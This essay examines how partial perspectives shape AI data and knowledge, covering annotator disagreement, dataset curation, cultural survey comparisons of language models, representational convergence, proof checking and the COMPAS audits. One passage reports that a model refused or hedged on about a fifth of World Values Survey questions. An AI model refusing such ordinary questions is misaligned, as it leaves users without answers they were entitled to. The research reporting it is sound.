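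The largest difference Aroyo and colleagues report is between the raters and the company's own safety experts, who write the guidelines for such work. The expert label and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the 350 conversations, or about 119. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. The ground truth for these conversations would therefore depend on whether engineers used the experts' labels or the crowd's. The experts may have noticed dangers that other people missed, or a company with a reputation to protect may be more cautious than its users. The ratings don't show which explanation is right.

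For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 language models about subjects of their own choosing and rate the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They gave the participants no guidelines on what a good answer was. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B rose seven places when the team counted only participants in Africa, and Llama 7B fell seven places when it counted only those in Asia. The top ten also changed considerably between random samples of 100 people, so some of these regional shifts may be due to chance.

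Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small panel chooses a model for everyone. They drew panels from their participants, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how other people had rated that model. Panels made up only of men tended to choose models that other participants liked less. Panels of 100 white Americans seemed to choose better for the American population as a whole than representative panels of 100 did, but worse for people who were not white. This is the same difficulty as with the joke about group B. Even the most popular model in the United States had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four they saw. The models date from 2023, and later ones might win larger shares.

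### Groups and individuals

The "ecological fallacy" is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, give an example from earlier research. White annotators may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white annotator is more likely to do so.

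One study tested how much knowing annotators' social groups helps predict their individual labels, using 22,360 social media comments and 5,002 annotators. The first model had a separate final layer for each annotator, which learned that person's habits from about 22 labels. The next version added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, another version assigned people to groups at random. The shared layers made no statistically significant difference, and the random groups worked about as well as the real ones. For male annotators, the scores out of 100 were 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones.

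A model that has already seen 22 of a person's labels may have little left to learn from that person's age, so this experiment doesn't show how well demographics predict the labels of someone new to the model. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested annotators the model had never seen. They trained a language model on five datasets in which American annotators had judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of texts. The model saw either the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an ID number for the annotator. When annotators from the training data labelled new texts, the demographic details improved the model's predictions somewhat and the ID numbers improved them much more. For annotators it had never seen, neither helped noticeably.

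The team found that nearly all the apparent gain from the details came from annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, so the model learns how she tends to label but nothing about Hispanic women.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, directly measured how much annotators' groups affected their labels in three datasets, including DICES. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in the labels a text received, and in DICES none explained more than 1.7%. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. In the invented example, two members of group A would agree 68% of the time, compared with 38% for a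 member of A and a member of B. The example is therefore much more extreme than a typical text in these datasets. But few of the texts are likely to be jokes about one particular group, and an average can hide a small number that divide people sharply.

Wang and colleagues also explain why researchers can find clear differences between groups and still fail to predict individuals. Averaging over many people cancels out their quirks but preserves the difference between groups. In the example, the label of one member of group B has a standard deviation of about 0.46, nearly as large as the gap of 0.5 between the groups. The average label of 50 members has a standard deviation of about 0.06. When the team gave language models the annotators' demographic profiles and had them reason about the effect, accuracy for individual labels barely changed, but the error in estimating the share of all annotators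 who would call a text offensive fell by about a third.

Earlier studies gave mixed evidence on how much annotators' demographic traits explain differences in their labels. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites a study by Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens that found systematic differences by age, gender, race and education, and an analysis of eight datasets in which such traits explained only a limited part of the variation. Maurer and colleagues reanalysed the offensiveness ratings from Pei and Jurgens's dataset, accounting for some annotators being stricter overall. No demographic trait then had a clear effect by itself, either there or in a second dataset on hate speech.

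Traits did matter in combination with each other or with the text. Older annotators reacted more strongly than younger ones to hateful words. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals, so comparing age groups alone would have missed the pattern. One apparent effect of religion was accidental. Hindu annotators happened to receive many of the texts full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters, and tended to rate them as not hateful. A researcher who looked only at the annotators might have attributed those ratings to religion.

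In a third dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that the most consistent predictors were whether annotators were fine with seeing a comment and whether they thought the site should remove it. These questions are very close to asking whether the comment is toxic, so the finding explains less than it seems to. In a fourth dataset, the team split the annotators into two similar halves and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both, which is a good reason not to base a theory on any one of them.

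### Asking annotators where they stand

If annotators' age and gender explain so little about a single judgment, a researcher could ask the annotators what influenced it. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried this with 30 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. The workers first wrote down their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how each had affected their lives. Then they rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretary job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had struck them as fair or unfair, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had shaped their view, and wrote a short explanation. Five later gave interviews of about an hour.

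Workers often drew on different parts of their identity for different texts. One Black woman explained her objection to the job advertisement by her gender and her objection to the beauty advertisement by her ethnicity. A fixed profile would have listed her gender and ethnicity without showing which one shaped each objection. Another worker first described the job advertisement as very fair, but while writing down her reasons she noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who speak the language perfectly. Some workers admitted that they were badly placed to judge certain things, such as the difficulties of disabled people, and Arzberger and colleagues count such admissions as a gain in accountability.

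The tags were less reliable than the comments. One worker objected that an advertisement for luxury products might make people on low incomes feel excluded, but she tagged the objection with her gender, so an engineer who used only the tags would have misread it. The comments could also be incomplete. In the interviews, another worker said she had left her approval of one passage out of her comment because she thought it was obvious.

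The task also upset some people. A man of mixed Black Caribbean and white background found it emotional to revisit childhood memories, and a white woman felt guilty thinking about her advantages. Another worker was uncomfortable until she learned that the recruitment website would not share her data. Several workers wrote only a word or two. Arzberger and colleagues interpret this as a choice to hold back, not a misunderstanding. That is plausible, but someone who wrote only "Women" could also have been in a hurry.

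The workers took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, so each of the two labels cost about £2.40. A project that needs a million labels could not pay that, and the team suggests using the method only for high-stakes or morally complicated cases. They also warn that a few personal details combined can reveal who a worker is.

The study had no comparison group. People asked on a form how their identity shaped a judgment are likely to come up with an answer, and the researchers had deliberately chosen texts with strong cues about gender. The results therefore show that crowd workers can give thoughtful accounts of their judgments, but not that these accounts are correct. Haraway would have shared this doubt, since she denied that people have direct access even to themselves.

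### The client's instructions

Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang did several weeks of fieldwork at two companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria, whose workers label images for clients. They concluded in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) that the labels mostly carry the interests and values of people above the annotators, whereas the research so far traces labels to the annotators themselves. The client chooses the categories and sends instructions, managers pass them on, and the annotators apply them. Annotators who think a category makes no sense can do little about it. The researchers also concluded that everyone involved had come to treat this as a normal technical matter.

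In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2022), Miceli, Julian Posada and Yang argued that the usual talk of biased annotators directs attention to the people with the least power over a dataset, when researchers should be examining those who commission and pay for it. On this view, asking annotators to reflect on their identity may even do harm, because it makes low-paid workers responsible for the client's choices. If a client's form offers "male" and "female" and no third option, annotators of every background will produce a dataset with two genders.

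The instructions annotators receive can easily affect the labels more than the mix of annotators does. Suppose the company tells its 100 annotators to mark a comment as offensive only if it contains a slur, and the joke about group B contains none. If everybody follows the rule, nobody marks the joke. If the company instead tells them to mark anything that might hurt the people it is about, almost everybody might mark it. No change in the proportions of groups A and B could change the number of marks that much.

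Instructions do not fully explain the labels in the three datasets that Wang and colleagues studied, where overall agreement among annotators with the same instructions was only 63% to 71%. Those annotators gave their impressions of offensive or unsafe language, however, while the companies that Miceli and colleagues visited were carrying out clients' orders. The client's power probably explains more where the instructions are detailed and somebody checks the work against them, and the annotators' outlook explains more where the task is to give an opinion. Two companies are too few to show how common either situation is. The disagreement in DICES between the experts and the crowd fits both explanations, since the experts write the rules but also have their own opinions.

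Under the rival explanation, labels are still situated, but they reflect the client's position rather than the annotators'. The client's influence is harder to trace, because a dataset may include the annotators' ages alongside their votes but seldom includes the emails in which the client changed the instructions.

### Bias in an archive's catalogue

Unlike these annotators, archivists have some control over the rules they work by. They write the descriptions people use to find letters, photographs and other records in a collection, and for a long time many considered this an objective task. Some now review old descriptions for biased language. They can't review everything by hand, since the Library of Congress alone adds about 10,000 items a day and has about 3,200 employees, only some of whom write descriptions.

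Havens, Terras and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, studied gender bias in the catalogue of a Scottish archive. In earlier papers, the team had defined gender-biased language, labelled a set of catalogue descriptions and trained models to find such language in others. The definition covers wording that simplifies, dehumanises or judges people in ways that restrict their gender identity, and wording that favours some people because of theirs. For the 2025 study, the team held a workshop with information and heritage professionals to find out what use the professionals would have for the models.

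One entry in the catalogue describes Dr. Susan Binnie Anderson (1898–1975). It says that she had difficulty keeping her medical career going as a young married woman with two small children, and that she twice tried to return to medicine full-time "but this just wasn't to be". The entry contains no insult or obvious stereotype, but a reader could object that it treats the end of a mother's career as fate and doesn't mention the rules and customs that may have stood in her way, or whether her husband's career suffered too. Another reader might see only a short, sympathetic summary. Havens and colleagues accept that some people will find gender bias in the entry and others won't.

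An archive has reasons to keep biased language that a company moderating comments would want to delete. A rewritten entry would be fairer to Dr. Anderson, but if the old one disappeared, historians would lose evidence of how cataloguers wrote about women doctors. The models were therefore meant to flag biased passages and leave the decision to the archivist.

The professionals regarded bias as inevitable, dependent on context and liable to change over time, while researchers in machine learning mostly treat it as a flaw to remove. Havens and colleagues concluded that the models could help professionals notice biased language, but could not find all of it or do so reliably. One difficulty is that words change meaning. "Queer" has been an insult and a term of pride, sometimes in the same decade, so a model trained on one group's labels may be wrong about another period or community. An archivist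 who disagrees with the model can ignore it, but the annotators in Miceli's account could seldom ignore a client's instructions.

### Researchers' position statements

Some researchers now include a position statement in their papers, a short passage about who they are and how that may have affected their work. D'Ignazio and Klein encourage this in *Data Feminism*. They hope these statements will show the limits of a claim and help readers and researchers see a position as a possible source of insight, not only as a threat to the results. For the book itself, they set targets for how many citations and examples should come from people of colour and other groups, had an assistant count them, and published the results, including the targets they had missed.

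Critics think the usual positionality statement achieves much less. According to Arzberger and colleagues, the political scientists Jessica Soedirgo and Aarie Glas observed that people too often reduce positionality to an identity checklist or a fixed declaration. Wanda Pillow warned in 2003 that writing about oneself can turn into a confession, as though admitting to a bias removed it. Jukka Savolainen and colleagues argued in 2023 that readers cannot verify these statements, and that the credibility of research should not depend on who did it.

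Mark Fathi Massoud pointed out in 2022 that the risks of disclosure fall mainly on scholars from marginalised groups. A heterosexual researcher who mentions their sexuality in a paper on hate speech risks nothing, but if a gay researcher does the same, readers may dismiss the paper as personal, and in some countries the researcher could be in danger. If statements are voluntary, the people with the least to lose from silence may stay silent, and their positions will remain what Haraway called unmarked. But if journals make statements compulsory, they force marginalised scholars to expose themselves.

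Haraway's essay supports much of the critics' case. She wrote that the many sides of a person can't be squashed into "cumulative lists" (p. 586), and a statement that its author is white, female, European and middle-class is such a list. It also relies on identity to do what she thought only critical positioning could do. Her argument gives less support to those who would drop the statements and let the evidence stand alone, since the evidence can't show which questions the researchers never thought to ask. She wanted people to answer for their claims, and a list of traits is a poor way of doing so. Klumbytė and colleagues had workshop participants discuss whom they felt accountable to while they were still designing their systems, when the answer could change the design, whereas a statement at the end of a finished paper comes too late to do that.

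Some positionality statements help the reader. Santy and colleagues list their team's countries of origin and ethnicities, but their most useful disclosure is that they approached the subject assuming that positionality can be "characterized, fixed, and quantified". A reader who doubts this assumption knows which results to doubt. Arzberger and colleagues disclose that none of them depends on crowd work for a living, which helps the reader judge their explanation of why a tired worker wrote only one word.

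Neither of these sentences exposes anyone's private life, and both could go into a paper from the start. Santy and colleagues suggest adding the personal details after a conference has accepted the paper, so that its reviewers don't learn who wrote it. But this means the reviewers, who are the readers best placed to ask whether a statement leaves something out, never see it.

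## Whether larger training sets escape a partial view

The many millions of people whose writing makes up a language model's training set cannot publish a statement about who they are, as a team of five researchers can, but at that scale it may not matter. Each has a partial view, but one writer will mention what another has missed, and their slants will pull in different directions. On this argument, a model trained on enough text from enough sources ends up with no particular point of view.

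Statistics partly supports the argument. Averaging cancels out people's individual quirks, as it did with the labels, and the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. An average over 10,000 people would therefore be about ten times as accurate as one over 100, but only if their errors don't tend in the same direction.

Suppose a country is split evenly between groups A and B, and 20% of group A and 70% of group B hold some opinion, which makes 45% overall. If members of group A write 90% of the text online, then about 25% of the texts in a random sample (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70%) will be by people who hold the opinion. The typical sampling error is about 4 percentage points with 100 texts and about 0.04 with a million, but the larger sample's estimate will still be close to 25% instead of 45%.

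A defender of scale can answer that a language model does more than take averages. In learning to predict text, it can learn that texts with different openings continue differently. A million texts would include 100,000 from group B, which may be enough to learn what its members think. The model would then contain both groups' views, and a user could ask for either.

Haraway opposed building wholes by summing partial views, partly because somebody has to choose the common scale. Her objection clearly applies to the 25%, since whoever collects the texts decides how much each group counts. It applies less clearly to a model that keeps the views apart, but such a model still needs all the views in its training text and has to produce the right one when a user asks.

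### Whose writing gets in

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that each step between a person's thoughts and the training set favours people whose views are already dominant. They acknowledge that it is easy to imagine a huge collection of web text as broadly representative, and give the example of Common Crawl, which holds petabytes of pages collected automatically over eight years.

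Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online. Harassment drives some people away from the big sites, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites cases in which Twitter suspended people who were receiving death threats but not the accounts that sent them. Software that collects pages by following links is less likely to find small communities, such as blogs where older people discuss age discrimination.

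Engineers then filter what they have collected. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. OpenAI built a far bigger training set for GPT-3, the much larger successor. Much of it came from Common Crawl pages that OpenAI selected with a program trained to find those most like GPT-2's training text.

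Another large collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, leaves out every page that contains any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex. This removes pornography, but also pages by gay men who call themselves twinks. In *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?*, Klein adds that the list excludes pages that criticize the words. She also cites Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, who found that the kind of filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 favors text with features associated with high social status.

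The Reddit figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they are several years old and describe the people who posted the links, who may not have written the linked pages. The argument about filtering is stronger, since adding more text through the same filter doesn't bring back what the filter removes. Bender, Gebru and colleagues therefore recommend that curators choose what to include, paying particular attention to communities that write little online, instead of collecting everything and then removing what they don't want.

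### Pooling views and including people

In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) apply the principles of their earlier book to language models and other recent systems. They again draw on Haraway, but one of their principles is that the most complete knowledge comes from synthesising many perspectives. A defender of scale could use this principle to argue for pooling the whole web.

The answer lies in how they think people should pool their views. D'Ignazio worked with activists across the Americas who track feminicide, the killing of women and girls because of their gender, to build a program that finds news reports of such killings. The activists refused to automate the work fully, because they thought no single definition of feminicide would fit every case and that reading the reports was a way of honouring the dead. They could reject a definition while the designers were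 still choosing it, whereas people whose texts end up in a training set cannot, and most never learn that their texts are there. Haraway wanted people to join their views by translating and correcting them, which is much closer to the activists' project than to a web crawl.

Klein and D'Ignazio also object that language models produce output from the centre of a probability distribution. In the invented country, a model that always gave the most likely answer would never produce the opinion found in 25% of the texts. A model that chose answers at random, in proportion to their frequency in the texts, would produce it a quarter of the time. The objection is therefore partly about a setting that engineers can change, though the second model would still underrepresent the opinion, which 45% of the people hold.

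In the earlier essay, Klein asks whether any community or group of communities could own and govern as much text as a large model needs, but she has no definite answer. She also writes that a single voice at the margins can tell us as much as a large group at the centre. This is plainly true when someone is checking a general claim. The woman whose symptoms weren't on her doctor's list revealed a gap in it that ten thousand typical patients could not have revealed.

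Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, go further and argue that AI can never be representative. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since a thousand carefully chosen people can represent a country's voting intentions quite well. A sample can represent a particular population on a particular question, though no dataset can represent everybody on everything. The paper's better argument is about people who left no record. Enslaved people wrote very few of the documents that historians of slavery rely on, and a larger crawl won't find documents that never existed. The historian Jessica Marie Johnson marks such gaps with a "null value", a term from databases, so that readers know somebody is missing. Klein and colleagues want model makers to do something similar and to name the perspectives in their data.

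They also wrote in January 2025 that more data and computing power no longer led to more accurate output, and called the hope of building general intelligence "a fool's errand". The first remark did not predict later progress well, since models have become far more capable, although size is only one reason for the improvement. The paper's philosophical claim, for which it cites Haraway among others, is that no single model will lead to complete knowledge, and this can be true of a very capable model.

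In Bianet's *Including women and people of color in datasets* (2026), an interview from November, Neda Atanasoski, a scholar of feminist science and technology studies at the University of Maryland, argues that including women and people of colour in datasets does not make a system feminist or antiracist. The interview concerns the domestic and care work that AI hides. The headline of the Turkish version, Bianet's *Neda Atanasoski* (2026), is that artificial feminist intelligence isn't concerned with workers' rights.

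Suppose a company assigns cleaners to people's homes through a voice app that often misunderstands cleaners with foreign accents. The company could fix the problem by collecting recordings from cleaners in fifty countries. The app would then work better for these cleaners, but it would set their pay and hours as before. The data would be more representative, but the company would still use them for the same purpose.

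This is a good reason to ask about a system's purpose, but it doesn't justify leaving the cleaners out. In some cases the purpose makes inclusion harmful. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-classification software often misclassified dark-skinned women. As Klein tells it, Buolamwini called for a ban on facial recognition rather than better training data, because more accurate software would probably have led to more surveillance of Black and brown people.

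### What language models answer in surveys

Researchers can test whether large models still reflect a particular point of view by comparing their answers to poll questions with people's answers. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises the early results. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models with American opinion polls and found that models tuned on human feedback leaned towards the opinions of liberal, well-off and well-educated Americans. The tuning uses people's ratings, so it adds the raters' preferences to what the model learned from the web.

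In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues compared answers from five of OpenAI's models with surveys from many countries. The answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), telling the later models which country to answer for brought them closer to the survey results for 71–81% of countries, but didn't remove the Western default.

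Tao and colleagues used a map on which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel place countries by their survey answers. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and taking part in public life. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) repeated the exercise with a wider range of models. All ten models that gave enough usable answers to be placed on the map fell in the self-expression half, including three Qwen models, which a Chinese company trained heavily on Chinese text. AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic speakers, did not move towards Arab survey results either.

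This counts against the view that a model simply takes on the views of its training text. The paper concludes that the pattern owes more to the test, ten questions in English, than to the data. That may be right, but there are other possible explanations. Companies also train models to be tolerant and polite, which could push all of them towards the same part of the map, and Chinese developers train on English web pages too. The ten positions can't show which explanation is correct.

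Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four recent models more thoroughly. They chose 101 questions from the 2017–2022 World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, work, democracy and gender roles. They compared the models' answers with those of people in thirteen countries, including Jordan, Kenya, India, China and Mexico, and scored the gap from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. When they asked in English without naming a country, the average gap was between 0.31 and 0.37.

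They then tried four kinds of prompt. The first put the question in the language of the country, the second also said the user came from there, the third told the model to answer as a person from there, and the fourth asked it to predict what a person from there would say. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap. A negative number means the model's answers moved further from the people's.

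| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

At best, GPT-5.4 closed about a fifth of its gap, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini did equally well, but refused or hedged on about a fifth of the questions. Asking in the local language, with no other change, made three of the four models slightly worse, so a user in Cairo who writes in Arabic shouldn't expect answers closer to Egyptian opinion.

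The scores make the models look worse than they are, because the 21,008 responses work out to one per question, country, prompt and model, and one answer can't match the spread of opinion in a divided population. If 60% of Jordanians say yes and 40% say no, a model that answers "yes" still has a gap of 0.4. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from disagreement within the population.

The result partly supports the defender of scale. GPT-5.4 came much closer to Jordanians' answers when it had to predict them than when it answered the questions itself, so its training had supplied information about Jordan that its default answers did not reflect. But the gains were mostly on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and much smaller on democracy and trust in institutions. This may be because people write a great deal about religion in the Middle East and much less about how far Jordanians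 trust their courts. If so, a prompt can only bring out what somebody wrote, which may be an outsider's stereotype. Wedgwood and colleagues cite earlier work in which naming a country led models to give stereotyped reasons for their answers.

*Jury Duty* (2026) compared models' ratings of pictures with those of Chinese and American raters. A model's average error was 0.81 rating points when it was told to judge as someone from the same culture as the picture, and 1.09 when it was told to judge as someone from the other culture. Nearly all of this improvement came from the label "Chinese" or "American", since the amount of detail in the persona and the language of the prompt made almost no difference. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that naming a country helps, but that the gain depends strongly on how the prompt is worded.

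Further training is the more expensive option. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) points out that a company might have to train a separate model for each culture among its users. It would then have to decide how many cultures there are and who belongs to each, much as the makers of ImageNet had to choose categories of people.

### Models that come to resemble one another

Some of the evidence for the scale argument comes from models' internal representations. A model's representation of an input is a long list of numbers, and inputs that the model treats as similar get similar lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their representations converge, even when they learn from different data. They suggested that the models are all approaching the same statistical description of the world that produced the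 data. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things.

To compare two models, Huh and colleagues found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model's representations and calculated the fraction that the two lists shared, so three shared neighbours gave a score of 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. The team also compared vision models given pictures with language models given only the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models better, though the highest score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a high score.

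If models trained on very different data reach similar results, partial data may matter less than the critics think. A collection of texts and a collection of photographs, for example, are partial in very different ways.

Later work has both strengthened and narrowed the hypothesis. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's representations into another's without having any text that both models had processed, which would be impossible if the two had no structure in common. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the models still agreed on which items were close neighbours.

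The agreement that remains could come from a shared world or from shared sources. Text models are trained on much of the same web, so Jha and colleagues' result fits either explanation. The match between pictures and captions is better evidence for a shared world, since a vision model can learn from photographs without text. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about for similar reasons. Anglers both photograph their trout and write about them, so a vision model and a language model may both associate trout with fishing rods, even though trout are rarely near a rod. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need data that was not selected for human purposes, or that was selected by people with very different purposes.

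Agreement between models can't by itself settle whether larger training sets escape a partial view. The ten models on the cultural map also agree with one another, but surveys show that many of the world's people don't hold the values those models share.

### A proof that a computer checks

Mathematics is the hardest case for the idea that partial sources limit what a model can find out. In 2026, AI models trained on human text, with all the gaps that Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe, repeatedly found proofs that a computer then verified. Some of these proofs settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

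A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. To prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, add them to get 2m + 2n + 2, and rewrite this as 2(m + n + 1), which is twice a whole number. The checker tests each of these steps. It has no information about who wrote the proof or what they had read, so it would give the same result for a student, a professor or a model trained mostly on text by young men on Reddit.

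This also limits one well-known criticism of language models. *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models* (Celis Bueno and Markelj, 2024) explains that for Bender, a model handles only the form of language, without the connection to the world that gives words meaning. This is a serious handicap for a claim about kidnappings in Nigeria, because the form of the sentence doesn't show whether it is true. It matters less for a formal proof, because the checker examines only the proof's form.

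Haraway wrote that rational knowledge does not pretend to be "fully self-contained or fully formalizable" (p. 590), and a checked proof seems to come close to being both. In another respect it is still the kind of claim she asked for, because anyone can rerun the checker and inspect every step. She also complained that mathematics and physics were "incorrectly caricatured" as exact and very simple (p. 589), and aimed her criticism at dreams of a perfectly known world. But the case counts against a stronger view that some readers take from her, that a claim's origin always affects how far we should trust it, because once the proof has passed the checker, the model's training data gives us no further evidence about whether the proof is valid.

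People still have to decide what the formal statement means. Lean, a widely used proof checker, defines any number divided by zero as zero, so it will accept a proof that 1/0 = 0. This is harmless to anyone who knows the convention, but a newcomer could mistake the result for a discovery about division. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to check the definitions to confirm that the theorem is the one mathematicians wanted. Partial sources can also affect which theorems a model finds, because people choose the problems and the published literature supplies most of the methods. If mathematicians had neglected a technique, a model might take longer to find it.

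Other subjects have weaker checks. Engineers can run a model's code against tests, but the people who wrote the tests may have forgotten a case. A hospital can compare a model's diagnosis with a blood test. Wedgwood and colleagues could score predictions about Jordan only because survey workers had asked Jordanians, and scoring predictions on a new question will take another survey. Nobody asked most enslaved people what they thought about their own lives, and nobody can ask them now, so there is nothing to check a model's answer against. A model that had never read Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes might still find a proof, but it has no way to work out what a particular woman on a plantation thought about her owner.

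## If every view is partial, why trust the critic's?

A proof checker gives the same result no matter who submits the proof, but few claims about data can be checked that way. Usually a reader has to decide whether to believe a critic, who also has a position. The objection that critics raised to ImageNet and to the Nigerian kidnapping figures therefore seems to apply to the critics as well.

The American philosopher Louise Antony named this problem the bias paradox in 1993. Feminists had attacked the ideal of impartial knowledge because nobody can leave their own position, but they had also attacked male scholars for being partial. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, asks how both complaints can stand. If impartiality is a bad ideal, it is unclear what is wrong with partiality. Applied to data, the argument is that every dataset is partial, so it makes no sense to blame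 one for lacking an impartiality that no dataset can have. Partiality is therefore not a fault, and a critic needs some other standard. The paradox extends to that standard too, because it will also come from a particular position.

*The Bias Paradox* (Engqvist, 2020) describes two versions of the argument against standpoint theory, which holds that all knowledge is situated and that some standpoints are less partial than others. In the first, these two claims contradict each other. This is easy to answer, since one street map can be more complete than another even though no map shows everything. In the second, both claims could be true, but nobody could know which standpoints are less partial, because judging between them would require a neutral position that nobody has. This version is harder to answer, and it affects anyone who has to choose between two critics.

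### One file, two audits

In 2016, reporters at the American news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that some courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. They obtained the scores of several thousand people in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who had a new arrest within two years. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, then analysed the same records and reached the opposite conclusion. These are ProPublica's counts:

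| Score and outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica started with the people who had no new arrest. COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants in this group (45%) as higher risk, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants (23%). The reporters concluded that the program was biased against Black people. Northpointe started with the people whom the program had rated as higher risk. In this group, 1,369 of the 2,174 Black defendants (63%) and 505 of the 854 white defendants (59%) had a new arrest. A high score therefore meant much the same for both groups, and the company concluded that the program was fair.

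Both calculations are correct. A defendant who won't be arrested again has reason to care about ProPublica's figure, and a judge looking at a high score has reason to care about Northpointe's. Mathematicians soon proved that the conflict is unavoidable. If two groups have different rates of new arrests, as these do (51% and 39%), an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both groups can't also make both kinds of error equally often in each.

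Both audits are partial, so pointing that out doesn't help a court choose between them. The court can choose by considering how it uses the score. If it jails people before trial because of a high score, the share of harmless people it locks up matters a great deal, and ProPublica's figure is more relevant. That judgment depends on a moral view about wrongful detention, which the court can state and others can dispute.

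Both audits also assumed that a new arrest meant a new crime. Police don't catch everyone who breaks the law, and they arrest more people where they patrol more. Comparing the audits could not reveal this problem, for the reason Harding gave about scientists who share the same values.

### When bias does harm

Antony responds to the paradox by arguing that bias is harmless in itself. A magician can entertain people with a bent coin that usually lands on the same side, but someone who bets on it thinking it is fair gets cheated. Antony also thinks people couldn't learn without biases, because any evidence fits more than one explanation. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4 and 6 will probably expect 8 next, following the rule 2n. The rule 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) also gives 2, 4 and 6, but its next number is 14. People choose 8 because they are biased toward simple rules.

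Antony argues that such preferences do harm in a society shaped by injustice, where the regularities people notice can be real and still mislead them. One of Antony's examples is the claim that most women value family over career, which is probably true. Used to explain why elite universities have so few women scientists, it suggests that women simply want different things, and it hides the conditions that make women, but not men, choose between the two. The rates of 51% and 39% in Broward County could mislead in the same way if someone used them to explain why Black defendants get higher scores.

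Antony thinks inquiry can still be objective to the extent that the people doing it don't mind how it turns out, so tobacco companies should not pay for research on smoking. By this standard, readers had good reason to be suspicious of Northpointe, which sold the program, and some reason to be suspicious of ProPublica, which had a better story if the algorithm was biased. But ProPublica had published its data, so anybody could redo both calculations. The organisations' interests could have influenced which figure each chose to calculate, but not whether the figure was right.

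Engqvist tries to remove the contradiction by separating two kinds of justification. People are subjectively justified in a belief if it fits their other beliefs, and objectively justified if their grounds also make it likely to be true. In his example, a company asks its staff whether skin colour affects a person's chance of becoming chief executive. Magnus, a white manager from a rich family, says no because he is certain that his colleagues would treat everyone fairly. Henry, a cleaner and a man of colour who went to a poor school, says yes because many people like him never get the education the job requires. Both answers fit what the men already believe, but only Henry's grounds make his answer likely to be true. Engqvist thinks all knowledge is situated in the sense that subjective justification depends on a person's experience, but that the better standpoint is the one with objective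 justification.

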